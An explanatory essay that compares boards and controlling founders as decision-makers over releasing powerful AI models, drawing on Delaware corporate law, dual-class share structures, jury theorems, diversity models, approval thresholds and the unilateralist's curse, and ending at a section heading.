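# Boards and founders as decision-makers about powerful technology: whose judgement is more reliable?

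## What does it mean for a board or a founder to be reliable?

Corporate governance is the set of rules and habits that determine who makes a company's decisions and who can overrule them. At companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), some of those decisions, such as whether to release a powerful new model or pause the training of the next one, affect people far beyond the company. Final legal authority usually belongs to a board of directors, which appoints, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. Under founder control, one or more founders hold enough votes or influence to prevail over the board and the other shareholders. Lawyers and economists have long argued about which arrangement is better for investors, which is a separate question from which one makes fewer harmful mistakes.

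Suppose a company has just finished training a model. Its sales staff expect the model to bring in several billion dollars within a year. Its testers have found that the model can help an attacker break into computer networks, and that the safeguards block most such requests but not all. A competitor is about two months behind.

When a board makes the final decision, the chief executive brings it a recommendation. The directors read the papers, question the executives and perhaps the head of testing, and vote. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, which governs many large American companies, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, three directors can therefore decide a vote if only five attend. The directors can also send the plan back for more tests, and they can dismiss a chief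 executive who goes ahead anyway.

A founder who controls the company is often also its chief executive, talks to the testers directly, and can decide the same afternoon. The board may still vote, but its directors know that Delaware law generally lets holders of a majority of the shareholder votes remove a director without giving a reason.

### What boards do, and what they leave to managers

Under Delaware law, a company's business runs "by or under the direction of" its board. At a large company this nearly always means direction, with the directors overseeing the managers who run the business. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps. Managers initiate and implement it, while someone else ratifies it before implementation and monitors the results. In the example, the product team proposes the release and carries it out, and the board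 approves it and watches what follows. Fama and Jensen saw this separation as a control on agency problems, which arise when people make decisions with other people's money. A plainer reason for the separation is that a team that has spent a year building a model is badly placed to judge whether it should be withheld.

A board's weak point is its information. Alces (2011), in *Beyond the Board of Directors*, estimated that typical directors of the largest multinationals spend about seventeen hours a month on the job, and observed that they learn almost everything about the firm secondhand. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. According to CNNMoney's *Is corporate governance really broken?* (2006), the law professor Franklin Gevurtz pointed out that top management is the main decision-making group at most large corporations, whatever the law provides.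 If the testers' warning doesn't get from the laboratory into the board papers, nine conscientious directors will all make the same mistake because they relied on the same misleading papers.

### How a founder controls a company that others mostly own

A founder who owns more than half of a company's shares controls it. A founder who owns a tenth can also control it if those are supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) gives the example of a company with 1,000 shares. The founder holds 91 shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 909 with one vote each, so the founder can outvote the public by 910 to 909 while owning 9.1% of the company. In general, if the founder's shares carry *k* votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs just over 1/(*k* + 1) of the equity to keep control.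 Lyft and Pinterest chose twenty votes a share, which lowers the threshold to about 4.8%.

Someone can also control a company without holding a majority of the votes. Delaware law treats a person as a controlling stockholder if they have a third of the votes and also run the business, provided that the combination gives them as much power in practice as a majority would. Control can also be very hard to undo. Elon Musk is the founder, chief executive and board chairman of SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI in February 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), his class of stock has ten votes a share and the right to elect most of the board. Fortune (2026) reported that only that class can vote him out, so he can't be removed from his posts unless he votes for it himself.

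Investors receive a claim on future profits, the right to sell that claim, and usually some votes. They do not receive the right to run the company, even where every share carries one vote. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note, explains that the stockholders' money is at risk but the directors manage the business. Large investors in private companies can bargain for more, including board seats. Buyers of ordinary shares in a founder-controlled company get less, and Shill (2023), in *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock*, called them second-class shareholders. The AI company Anthropic told prospective buyers in October 2026 that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that comes to a shareholder vote. Investors increasingly accept such terms. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg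 (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 41% of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous 45 years.

Bebchuk and Kastiel worry about how a small stake affects a founder's incentives. Suppose that keeping things as they are is worth $100 million to the founder personally, in pay, prestige or freedom of action. A founder who owns 10% of the company gains from a change only if it adds more than $1 billion to the company's value, because the founder's share of $1 billion is $100 million. At 5%, the change must add more than $2 billion. Even a talented founder has a reason to block a change that adds less, however good it would be for the other owners.

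That sum covers only losses to shareholders. If attackers use the model to shut down a hospital, most of the loss falls on people who own no shares. One legal response is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of that purpose, so the hospital would have no claim under this law, though it might have one under another. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

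Few companies leave decisions entirely to a founder or entirely to a board. Founders sit on boards and often chair them, and boards depend on founders for information, especially when the founder understands the technology and the directors do not. Delaware even allows a board to have only one member. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, through a single share with no claim on profits, yet a separate trust elects a majority of the directors. The useful questions about any company are therefore how many people must agree on a decision, how independently they have examined the evidence, and whether any of them could stop the founder.

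### Reliability, speed, legitimacy and profit

A reliable decision-maker makes few mistakes, with each mistake weighted by the harm it does. Stopping a useful product counts as a mistake, as does releasing a dangerous one. Suppose two decision-makers each make a hundred release decisions. The first makes ten mistakes that cost $10 million each. The second makes two, one costing $10 million and the other $5 billion. The second is right more often but is far less reliable by this measure, because its mistakes do about fifty times as much damage.

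People often praise or blame a way of deciding for its speed or legitimacy, which are different from reliability. Speed improves reliability only where delay itself does harm, as when a company is slow to withdraw a model that criminals are already using. Legitimacy concerns whether the people affected by a decision have good reason to accept the decider's authority. An elected committee could have legitimacy and still misread test results that an unelected founder could read correctly.

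Profit causes the most confusion, because most of the data on boards and founders consist of profits and share prices. These measure reasonably well how a company serves its owners, but they are poor measures of harm to anyone else. The model in the example could earn the company its billions and also help attackers break into the hospital's network, and the share price would reflect the break-in only if courts, customers or regulators made the company pay for it.

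### Why these decisions are hard to judge afterwards

A bank can check a loan officer's judgement against thousands of repayments, but decisions to release a frontier model are rare, and a short record proves very little. Suppose a company has made ten risky releases without a disaster and, for simplicity, that each carried the same independent chance of one. At the 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with a chance of disaster as high as about 26% per release, since 0.74 to the power of ten is roughly 0.05. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 releases without a disaster.

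Feedback is also slow, and there is less of it for refusals than for releases. Harm may appear years after a release, when the directors have moved on and other causes have contributed. If a company never releases a model, nobody can be sure whether the refusal was wise, because there is no record of what the model would have done. Some errors also leave no chance to learn and change course. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies.

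Courts do not fill the gap, because they mostly examine how directors decided rather than whether they were right. Delaware's own summary, *The Delaware Way*, describes deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. For public benefit corporations, the law explicitly requires that the decision be informed, disinterested and one that at least some people of sound judgement would approve. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) reports that a Delaware court first applied that test in July 2026. The directors had approved a financing that could lift two investors' holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%, and the court dismissed the other stockholders' claims without having to decide whether the deal was good.

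Any comparison of boards with founders therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. Mathematical models show what follows from their assumptions, not whether those assumptions hold. Experiments can isolate a cause, but they usually involve strangers and small stakes. Company records involve real stakes but mostly measure returns. A single boardroom crisis can show that something is possible without showing how common it is.

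### Three kinds of diversity

Claims that diverse boards decide better often conflate three kinds of difference between members. Members can differ in demographic background, such as sex, ethnicity or age, in what they know and how they reason (diversity of judgement), and in what they want.

Diversity of judgement can help a board catch errors. A security engineer and an economist, for example, are likely to overlook different things, so one may notice what the other missed. Demographic diversity helps in this way only to the extent that people from different backgrounds bring different knowledge to the question at hand. Sometimes they do, but directors from six countries who all made their careers in the same kind of bank may well overlook the same network security risks. There are other reasons to want a demographically mixed board, such as fairness, and these hold whether or not the board's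 decisions improve.

Directors can also differ in their interests. A director appointed by an investor and a director whose task is to protect the public may agree on every fact about the model and still vote differently, because one will accept a risk that the other will not. Their vote settles this conflict without making the board's estimates more accurate. The conflict can be useful, since someone who stands to lose from a release has a motive to look for flaws in it, but it also gives directors a motive to withhold information.

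The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors shows that a group can have one kind of variety without the others. By Lichtenberg's account, its trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Their knowledge varies widely, but all four are men. The company's filing also describes the trust as a body of financially disinterested people, so it aims for no variety in one important kind of interest.

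### The case for each side

The first argument for a board is that nobody understands the model, the attackers, the law and the market equally well, and a board can bring together people who understand each of them. *Why a Board?*, by the legal scholar Bainbridge, draws on a large body of experiments to argue that groups often make better decisions than individuals. Bainbridge also granted, in an exchange quoted in *Still wondering what corporate boards are good for* (Fox, 2006), that teams have cognitive biases of their own. The second argument is that a board adds restraint. The person who most wants to release the model has to persuade people who did not build it and who can say no without losing their seats. This gives the board a chance to stop a founder's mistake, whether it comes from tiredness, vanity, bad information or simple misjudgement.

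The case for the founder begins with expertise. Someone who has built such systems for a decade may learn more from the testers' report than nine part-time directors do, and the decision could be worse if the directors outvote that person. A founder can keep to one policy for years where a board might drift between compromises, and can act within hours when a released model turns out to be dangerous. Responsibility is also clearer, because a founder who decides alone cannot assume, as each of nine directors can, that a colleague has read the technical appendix.

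Control also protects a founder from impatient investors. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX’s supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, cite Alphabet, Google's parent, whose founders kept funding AI research and self-driving cars for years while Wall Street analysts pressed them to cut the spending. Control would also protect a founder who held back a profitable model because it was dangerous, which a board that answers to impatient shareholders might find harder to do.

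Sonnenfeld and Tian liken the record of founder control to a barbell, with some of the greatest business successes at one end and spectacular ruin at the other, and they do not claim that it suits most companies. They add that one share, one vote did not prevent the worst corporate collapses, but founders dominated two of the companies they name, FTX and Theranos. An investor who holds shares in many firms may accept this record, since the gains from the successes can outweigh the losses from the failures. But if a release goes badly enough, it also harms people outside the company, who have no such portfolio to offset the harm.

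## When are several judgements more accurate than one?

The mathematical case for deciding by committee goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, argued that a majority vote can be much more accurate than any single voter. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter is right more than half the time (competence) and that one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely (independence). The simplest version also assumes that all voters are equally accurate. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty.

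For an odd number of voters *n*, each right with probability *p*, the probability that the majority is right is

*F*(*p*, *n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with *k* running from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. Each term is therefore the chance that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum adds these chances for every *k* that is a majority.

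Suppose seven directors must decide whether to release a powerful model, and each is independently right 70% of the time. The board decides correctly if at least four of them are right. The chance of exactly four is 35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³, or 22.7%. The chances of five, six and seven are 31.8%, 24.7% and 8.2%, so the board is right 87.4% of the time. It therefore makes fewer than half as many mistakes as any one of its directors, and is more accurate than a founder who is right 80% of the time. If each director is right only 60% of the time, the board is right 71.0% of the time, and it would need seventeen such directors to be more accurate than that founder. If each director is right less than 50% of the time, every extra pair of directors makes the board less accurate.

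| Each member is right | 3 members | 7 members | 15 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 29.0% | 21.3% |
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| 70% of the time | 78.4% | 87.4% | 95.0% |
| 80% of the time | 89.6% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With more tosses, a correct majority becomes more likely. The comparison assumes there is a correct answer, so it does not cover directors who differ only in how much risk they will accept. The theorem also gives all mistakes equal weight, so greater accuracy means greater reliability only if the remaining mistakes are not the most harmful ones.

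### Shared error

Real boards are most likely to violate the independence assumption, which can fail even if no director copies another. A secret ballot stops directors from influencing each other's votes, but the same board papers can still mislead them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other shared influences, including concepts, methods, and noise or heat in the room.

A small change to the example shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Suppose that half the time the seven directors all repeat one briefing, which is right 70% of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently as before. Each director is still right 70% of the time, but the board's accuracy falls to the average of 70% and 87.4%, which is 78.7%. That is below the founder's 80%. The founder is more accurate than the board whenever the directors repeat the briefing in more than about 43% of decisions.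 If they repeat it in half, adding directors helps only in the half they judge independently, so even an enormous board could not exceed 85%.

The briefing in that example is no worse than a director's own judgement, but evidence that misleads most of the people who see it does more damage. Suppose that four decisions in five come with clear evidence, on which each director is right 80% of the time, and the fifth comes with misleading evidence, on which each is right only 30% of the time. A director's overall accuracy is again 70%. The board of seven is right in 96.7% of the clear cases but only 12.6% of the misleading ones, where a single director would do better. Its overall accuracy is 79.9%. Adding more directors raises this to only about 80.7%, with thirteen of them, after which it falls back towards 80%, because a very large board would almost always be right in the clear cases and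 wrong in the misleading ones.

This is an example of what the encyclopedia calls a fundamental tension between competence and independence. Directors' errors are independent only if we hold fixed everything the directors have in common, including any misleading evidence. But once the evidence is fixed, we cannot assume that each director is more likely to be right than wrong. The encyclopedia therefore accepts that larger groups tend to be more accurate, provided that people are competent more often than not, but rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible.

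How much shared errors reduce a majority's accuracy also depends on their pattern, which a single number can't capture. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) studies juries in which every pair of jurors has the same correlation. A correlation of zero means two jurors' successes are unrelated, and a correlation of one means they are always right or wrong together. If three jurors are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right 84.4% of the time when they are independent, but only 75% of the time, the same as one juror, when they are perfectly correlated.

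With a correlation of 0.2, the jury's accuracy depends on the rest of the pattern of errors. One standard way of modelling that pattern gives 78.8%, while another gives 84.4%, the same as with no correlation. Kaniovski calculated that the true figure could lie anywhere from 70% to 90%. At the bottom of that range, errors mostly come in pairs, so the two jurors who are wrong outvote the one who is right. At the top, a juror errs either alone, and is outvoted, or together with both of the others. So three competent people whose errors are only mildly correlated can be less accurate as a group than any one of them alone. Knowing that directors sometimes make the same mistakes is therefore not enough to tell whether their board is more accurate than a single director.

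### When one expert beats a majority

The founder may also be a better judge than the directors. Suppose a founder who is right 80% of the time sits on a board with six directors who are each right 60% of the time. If all seven have one vote and their errors are independent, the majority is right 76.6% of the time, so the founder would do better alone. If the directors are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 89.2% of the time, and the founder would do worse alone. Colleagues who are somewhat less accurate than the expert can still help, but not if the gap is too large.

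Shared errors tighten that limit. Lundberg proved in *The Importance of Expertise in Group Decisions* (2017) that even when an expert is only slightly more accurate than competent colleagues, a majority vote will be less accurate than the expert for some number of colleagues whose errors are similar enough. This happens because every vote counts equally. If ten directors have all adopted the same consultant's opinion, that opinion gets ten votes.

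However, Lundberg also proved that a group will believe the wrong thing no more often than its best member would, provided the members pool their information and correctly allow for how accurate each of them is and how far their information overlaps. This holds for any group size and any pattern of errors. If the best member is right 90% of the time, the group will believe the wrong thing at most 10% of the time, although it may also find the evidence evenly balanced in up to 20% of cases. In the example with the 60% directors, the best policy is to follow the founder unless at least five of the six directors disagree. This policy is right 81.4% of the time, more often than either the founder alone or a simple majority.

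A majority vote can also waste information that lies only in the combination of people's signals. Lundberg describes three people whose individual signals are no better than coin flips, but the number of signals pointing to option A is always odd when A is correct and even when B is. Anyone who knows this pattern and sees all three signals can always find the right answer, while a majority vote finds it only a quarter of the time. Lundberg concedes that there is no obvious way to arrange for such patterns, but the example shows why it matters whether a board discusses its evidence or only votes.

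All this assumes that everyone knows who the expert is, which is a lot to assume for release decisions. A person who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least eight out of ten decisions right, so a short record cannot distinguish an exceptional founder from an ordinary director. Founders also did not get their position by showing that they judge risks well. A majority vote often does worse than the best judge in the group would alone, but it doesn't require anyone to identify that judge beforehand.

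### Hong and Page's theorem

In Condorcet's model, voters' judgements differ only by chance. A second argument for groups concerns people who think differently. Its best-known result comes from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, a 2004 paper in which Hong and Page studied groups searching for the best of many possible solutions, such as designs for an engine. By diversity, Hong and Page meant differences in how people represent a problem and look for answers.

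In their computer simulation, 2,000 solutions lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with steps 1, 4 and 11 checks the solution one place ahead and moves there if its value is higher. It then does the same with four places and eleven places, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one got stuck, and they keep taking turns until none of them can find a higher value.

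There are 1,320 possible solvers of this kind. Hong and Page ranked them by how well they did alone, then compared a group of the ten best with ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the best solvers averaged 92.56 as a group and the random ones 94.53. The best solvers resembled each other, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. The random solvers were also only slightly weaker individually, since in one typical run the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

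Their theorem rests on four conditions:

- No solver ever moves to a worse solution.
- Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver can improve on it.
- One solver has the highest average score.

Hong and Page proved from these conditions that, with probability one, there is a group size and a larger pool size for which a random group outperforms an equally large group of the best solvers in the pool. A large enough random group will contain every type of solver, so it never gets stuck short of the best solution, because some member can always find a better one. If the pool is large enough, copies of the single best solver will fill the entire group of the best, and that group will get stuck wherever one copy would.

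*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates this with three solvers and four solutions, A to D, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The first solver can only get from A to B and from C to D, the second only from B to C, and the third only from A to B. If every starting point is equally likely, the first solver averages 0.75 and the other two 0.6875 each. The first and second together reach D from anywhere and score 1, while the first and third together score 0.75, the same as the first alone. So two people with the same individual score can add very different amounts to the same group, depending on whether they can make progress where the others cannot. This part of Hong and Page's argument seems right, and it is a reason not to fill a board by ranking candidates individually.

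### The dispute over the theorem

Page went further in a 2007 book and compared the truth of "diversity trumps ability" to that of 1 + 1 = 2. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), replied that the theorem was wrong as published and trivial once corrected. The error is that the published conditions allow two solutions to have the same value, so a solver can move between them without improving anything. Requiring every solution to have a different value removes the error.

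Thompson's charge of triviality is more serious. She imagines six types of solver, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group with all six types. Ten thousand throws will produce well over fifty copies of the best type, so the fifty best solvers are all the same. It is not surprising that a group with all six types beats fifty copies of one of them. An employer can't hire fifty copies of an applicant, and a company looking for seven good directors will end up with seven different people whether or not it values diversity.

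Romaniega adds that the theorem also requires all solvers to value solutions in the same way, and implies that the random group always agrees unanimously on the best answer. Neither can safely be assumed of a board where one director represents an investor and another is there to protect the public. Romaniega argues that the theorem really depends on somebody being *able* to improve a solution where the others fail, and offers a version without clones in which the more able group does better.

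Thompson's criticism of the simulation has held up less well. She attributed the random groups' success to randomness, because groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's own measure of diversity did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found that the measure was at fault. Groups they deliberately assembled to cover as many different step lengths as possible clearly beat the random ones. They also cite a 2017 reply by Daniel Kuehn, which in their view shows that Thompson's remaining objections do little to undermine political theorists' use of the result. That seems too generous to the theorem, whose proof does rely on clones, although the simulation doesn't, since its ten best solvers were all different.

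Grim and colleagues first confirmed the original result. In 1,000 runs with groups of nine, the random group averaged 94.82 against 92.53 for the best performers, and scored higher in 97.6% of runs. But neighbouring solutions on the original circle have unrelated values, so a solver who does well on one random circle has no advantage on the next, and the "best" solvers were just the luckiest. The researchers then smoothed the circle by setting random values only at intervals and drawing straight lines between them. Skill now carried over from one problem to another, as one would expect of an expert. Once the average interval exceeded about four places, the best performers won narrowly. At an interval of six, they averaged 0.760 against 0.756 for the random group.

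Random groups again beat groups of the best performers when solvers could use a wider range of step lengths, and they usually did better when all members made proposals at once instead of taking turns. Smaller groups favoured the best performers, which matters for boards because the groups in these tests had three, six or nine members. Groups that mixed top performers with random solvers often beat groups made up of only one type. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

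### Releasing or withholding

A board often has to answer yes or no, but Weymark (2015) pointed out in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* that the theorem's conditions cannot all hold when there are only two options. Suppose withholding the model is right and releasing it is wrong. No solver ever moves to a worse option, so anyone who starts at "withhold" stays there. Every solver must also fail from some starting point, which can only be "release", so no solver can move away from "release". But the third condition requires at least one who can. The same contradiction arises if releasing is right.

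Weymark is therefore correct, and nobody can cite the theorem as proof that a diverse board will vote better on whether to release a model. Diversity may still help in such a vote, but the theorem has no bearing on it. The theorem's conditions can be consistent when there are at least three options, and a company usually has that many. It could release the model to a few vetted customers, remove the riskiest capability, or wait a month for better safeguards. People who think differently from one another may well come up with a plan that a uniform group would miss.

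Even then, the model leaves out the hardest part of the decision, which is judging how good each option is. Hong and Page's solvers see the exact value of every solution they look at, so they never disagree about which of two is better. Directors arguing about whether the safeguards are good enough don't know exactly how good they are.

*Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* (Duijf 2026) models this kind of yes-or-no question. In the model, there are 13 or 17 independent sources of evidence, some more accurate than others, and each person consults five of them and follows the majority. Duijf compared teams of the nine most accurate individuals with teams of nine whose sources overlapped as little as possible. The diverse teams were more accurate when the sources were right 70% or 75% of the time on average, and the expert teams were more accurate at 55% or 60%. At 65%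 the results were close. It made little difference whether team members shared their conclusions or their evidence.

The experts shared so many sources that any two of them disagreed at most a quarter of the time when they voted on their conclusions, and the team was never more than 1.7 percentage points better than its best member. Whenever the expert team beat the diverse teams in those votes, so did the best individual. This is probably the theory's strongest support for relying on a founder, because evidence about the dangers of a new kind of model may well be poor, and with poor evidence one excellent judge did better than nine varied ones. But Duijf, as the modeller, knew who the excellent judge was, and investors backing a founder do not. Duijf advises choosing people for their diversity while keeping out the weakest sources.

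In these results, groups decide better when their members are competent and make different errors, and a company can add directors without gaining either advantage. In the example where seven directors repeat the same briefing half the time, expanding the board to fifteen raises its accuracy from 78.7% to 82.5%. Halving how often the original seven repeat the briefing raises it to 83.0%. A board that gets most of its information from management might therefore gain more from one independent report by the testers than from eight new directors.

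## Which mistakes does each arrangement make, and what do they cost?

Condorcet's theorem treats all mistakes alike, but a company can get a release decision wrong in two very different ways. It can approve a release it should have stopped (a wrong approval) or stop one that should have gone ahead (a wrong refusal). A wrong approval can kill people, while a wrong refusal usually means that the company loses sales and its customers go without a useful tool. Which mistake a company makes more often depends heavily on how many people have to approve a release.

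### Raising the approval threshold

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) model this trade-off in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. In their model, several equally able people judge projects that are either good or bad. Each person is more likely to approve a good project than a bad one. They all want the same outcome and report only a yes or a no.

In a committee, everyone judges the project, and it goes ahead if the yes votes reach the approval threshold. In a hierarchy, the project moves up a chain of people and stops at the first no. In a polyarchy, it passes from one person to the next until somebody approves it.

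Condorcet's sum also gives the chance that a committee approves a project, if *p* is taken as each member's chance of approving that kind of project and the sum starts at the approval threshold, which need not be a majority. Raising the threshold by one vote removes a term from the sum for both good and bad projects, so a higher threshold always means fewer wrong approvals and more wrong refusals.

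Sah and Stiglitz call a wrong refusal a Type I error and a wrong approval a Type II error. Writers on drug approval often use these labels the other way round, because they start by assuming that a drug doesn't work.

Suppose anyone judging alone approves 80% of good releases and 30% of bad ones, and one release in ten is bad. A wrong refusal causes a loss of 1 and a wrong approval a loss of 100. A founder who decides alone then loses an average of 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3 per release through wrong approvals and 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18 through wrong refusals, or 3.18 in total. The table compares this loss with that of a board of seven whose members make independent errors.

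| Who must approve | Good releases approved | Bad releases approved | Average loss if a wrong approval costs 100 | Average loss if a wrong approval costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One founder | 80.0% | 30.0% | 3.18 | 0.21 |
| Any one of seven | 99.999% | 91.8% | 9.18 | 0.09 |
| Three of seven | 99.5% | 35.3% | 3.53 | 0.04 |
| Four of seven | 96.7% | 12.6% | 1.29 | 0.04 |
| Five of seven | 85.2% | 2.9% | 0.42 | 0.14 |
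| Six of seven | 57.7% | 0.38% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| All seven | 21.0% | 0.02% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Nobody (release everything) | 100% | 100% | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| Nobody (release nothing) | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If a wrong approval counts as a loss of 100, a board that decides by simple majority loses less than half as much as the founder. Requiring six votes cuts the loss by another two thirds, even though the board then refuses more than two in five good releases. Requiring unanimity is worse than requiring six votes, because six votes already stop all but 0.38% of bad releases and a unanimous board refuses almost four in five good ones.

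If both mistakes are equally harmful, the ranking changes. The simple majority loses 0.04, the founder 0.21, the six-vote board 0.38 and the unanimous board 0.71. For an ordinary product, where a failure does about as much harm as a missed success, a company that insists on near-unanimity would do better to let its founder decide.

The last two rows show that moderately good judgement can be worse than none if the decision-maker ignores what each mistake costs. When a wrong approval costs 100, the founder and even the majority board do worse than a company that never releases anything. When both mistakes cost the same, the founder does worse than a company that releases everything without review.

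A founder can take those losses into account by demanding stronger evidence before approving a release. Suppose the founder forms an overall impression of each release, with errors that follow a bell curve, and approves only those above a cut-off. With the best cut-off in this example, the founder approves 14% of good releases and 0.7% of bad ones, for a loss of 0.85. One person can therefore be as cautious as a board, but only by refusing nearly all releases. To match the six-vote board, a founder would have to be right about 96% of the time, on good and bad releases alike. Some founders may be that accurate, but a short record would not be enough to show it.

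### Finding the best threshold

Sah and Stiglitz also derived a rule for choosing the threshold. In the example, a director is 2.67 times (0.8/0.3) as likely to vote yes on a good release as on a bad one, and 0.286 times (0.2/0.7) as likely to vote no. Multiplying the ratios for each vote gives the strength of the board's combined evidence. Five yes votes and two no votes give 2.67⁵ × 0.286², or about 11.0 to one in favour of the release being good.

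Releasing everything would lose 10 on average and releasing nothing would lose 0.9, so the evidence for release must be at least 10/0.9, or 11.1 to one. Five votes fall just short of this, which is why the losses for five and six votes are almost the same. Six votes give about 103 to one, well above the threshold.

By the same calculation, a simple majority is the best rule if a wrong approval is between about 1.1 and 11 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Requiring five votes is best up to 99 times, six up to about 925 times, and all seven up to about 8,600 times. Beyond that, the company should not release a model on these directors' word alone, even if they all vote yes.

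Nobody knows these figures for a real frontier model, but a board can choose a sensible threshold without knowing them exactly. If the loss from a wrong approval is 1,000 rather than 100, the six-vote board loses 0.76 per release, barely more than the 0.73 lost under unanimity and far less than the 12.6 lost under a simple majority. Sah and Stiglitz proved more generally that the best threshold rises as the mix of projects gets worse. It also rises when a committee gains members, though by less than the number of new members.

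No voting threshold can correct an error that all the directors share. If all seven directors follow the same briefing half the time, and that briefing is no more reliable than one director's judgement, they will approve at least 15% of bad releases even if approval must be unanimous.

The model also gives some support to letting founders act freely. In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) compared hierarchies with polyarchies and judged the conditions under which polyarchies make more profit to be more plausible. This fits ordinary business well, since the backers of a failed product lose what they put in, while a success can repay them many times over. It fits dangerous technology much less well, because profit leaves out most of the harm to outsiders.

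### Several companies and one dangerous product

A strict threshold inside one company does not bind its competitors. Sah and Stiglitz remark in a footnote that an economy with many firms is roughly "a polyarchy of hierarchies". Each firm may require many approvals before it acts, but if five firms can build the same dangerous model, the public is exposed to it as soon as one of them approves it.

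*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. In its example, several people can each take some step alone, and all of them care only about the common good. Each person estimates the step's value, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person determines whether the step happens. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them overestimates the value of a harmful step by enough to take it.

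If the true value is *V*, the errors have the cumulative distribution *F*, and there are *N* people, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. Suppose the step's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that somebody goes ahead is then 16% with one person, about 50% with four, and 58% with five, even though nobody in this model is selfish or reckless and their estimates are right on average.

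Bostrom and colleagues give the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one person to do it. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two in 1859 and expected little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Better boards inside companies reduce the risk that at least one company goes ahead with a bad release, but they don't remove it. With the table's figures, if five founders each decide alone about the same bad release, and each approves it with probability 0.3, at least one goes ahead 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If each company instead has a board of seven that decides by simple majority, this falls to 49%.

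Stricter boards do much better, provided every company has one. If all five require six votes out of seven, a bad release gets through only 1.9% of the time. A good one still reaches the public 98.6% of the time, because five companies each get a chance to approve it. But if four companies adopt that rule and the fifth leaves the decision to its founder, the chance of a bad release rises to 31%. These figures assume the companies judge independently. If they all rely on the same flawed safety test, they are likely to approve the same bad release together.

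One remedy that Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for each person to require a higher estimate of a step's value before acting. If the value and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1, each person in a group of two should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if it is above 1. Alternatively, the group could share its information, take a majority vote, or let one member decide for everyone. In their model, even letting only the tallest person act removes most of the losses, although a majority vote does better. The curse is therefore an argument against many independent deciders, and a single founder with authority over the whole industry would avoid it just as a single board would.

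The same problem occurs in reverse when any one person can block a step. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Under such a rule, the person with the most pessimistic estimate decides. This is why the unanimous board in the table refuses so many good releases, and why giving every director a veto is a poor way to make a board careful.

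### Is the curse as bad as it looks?

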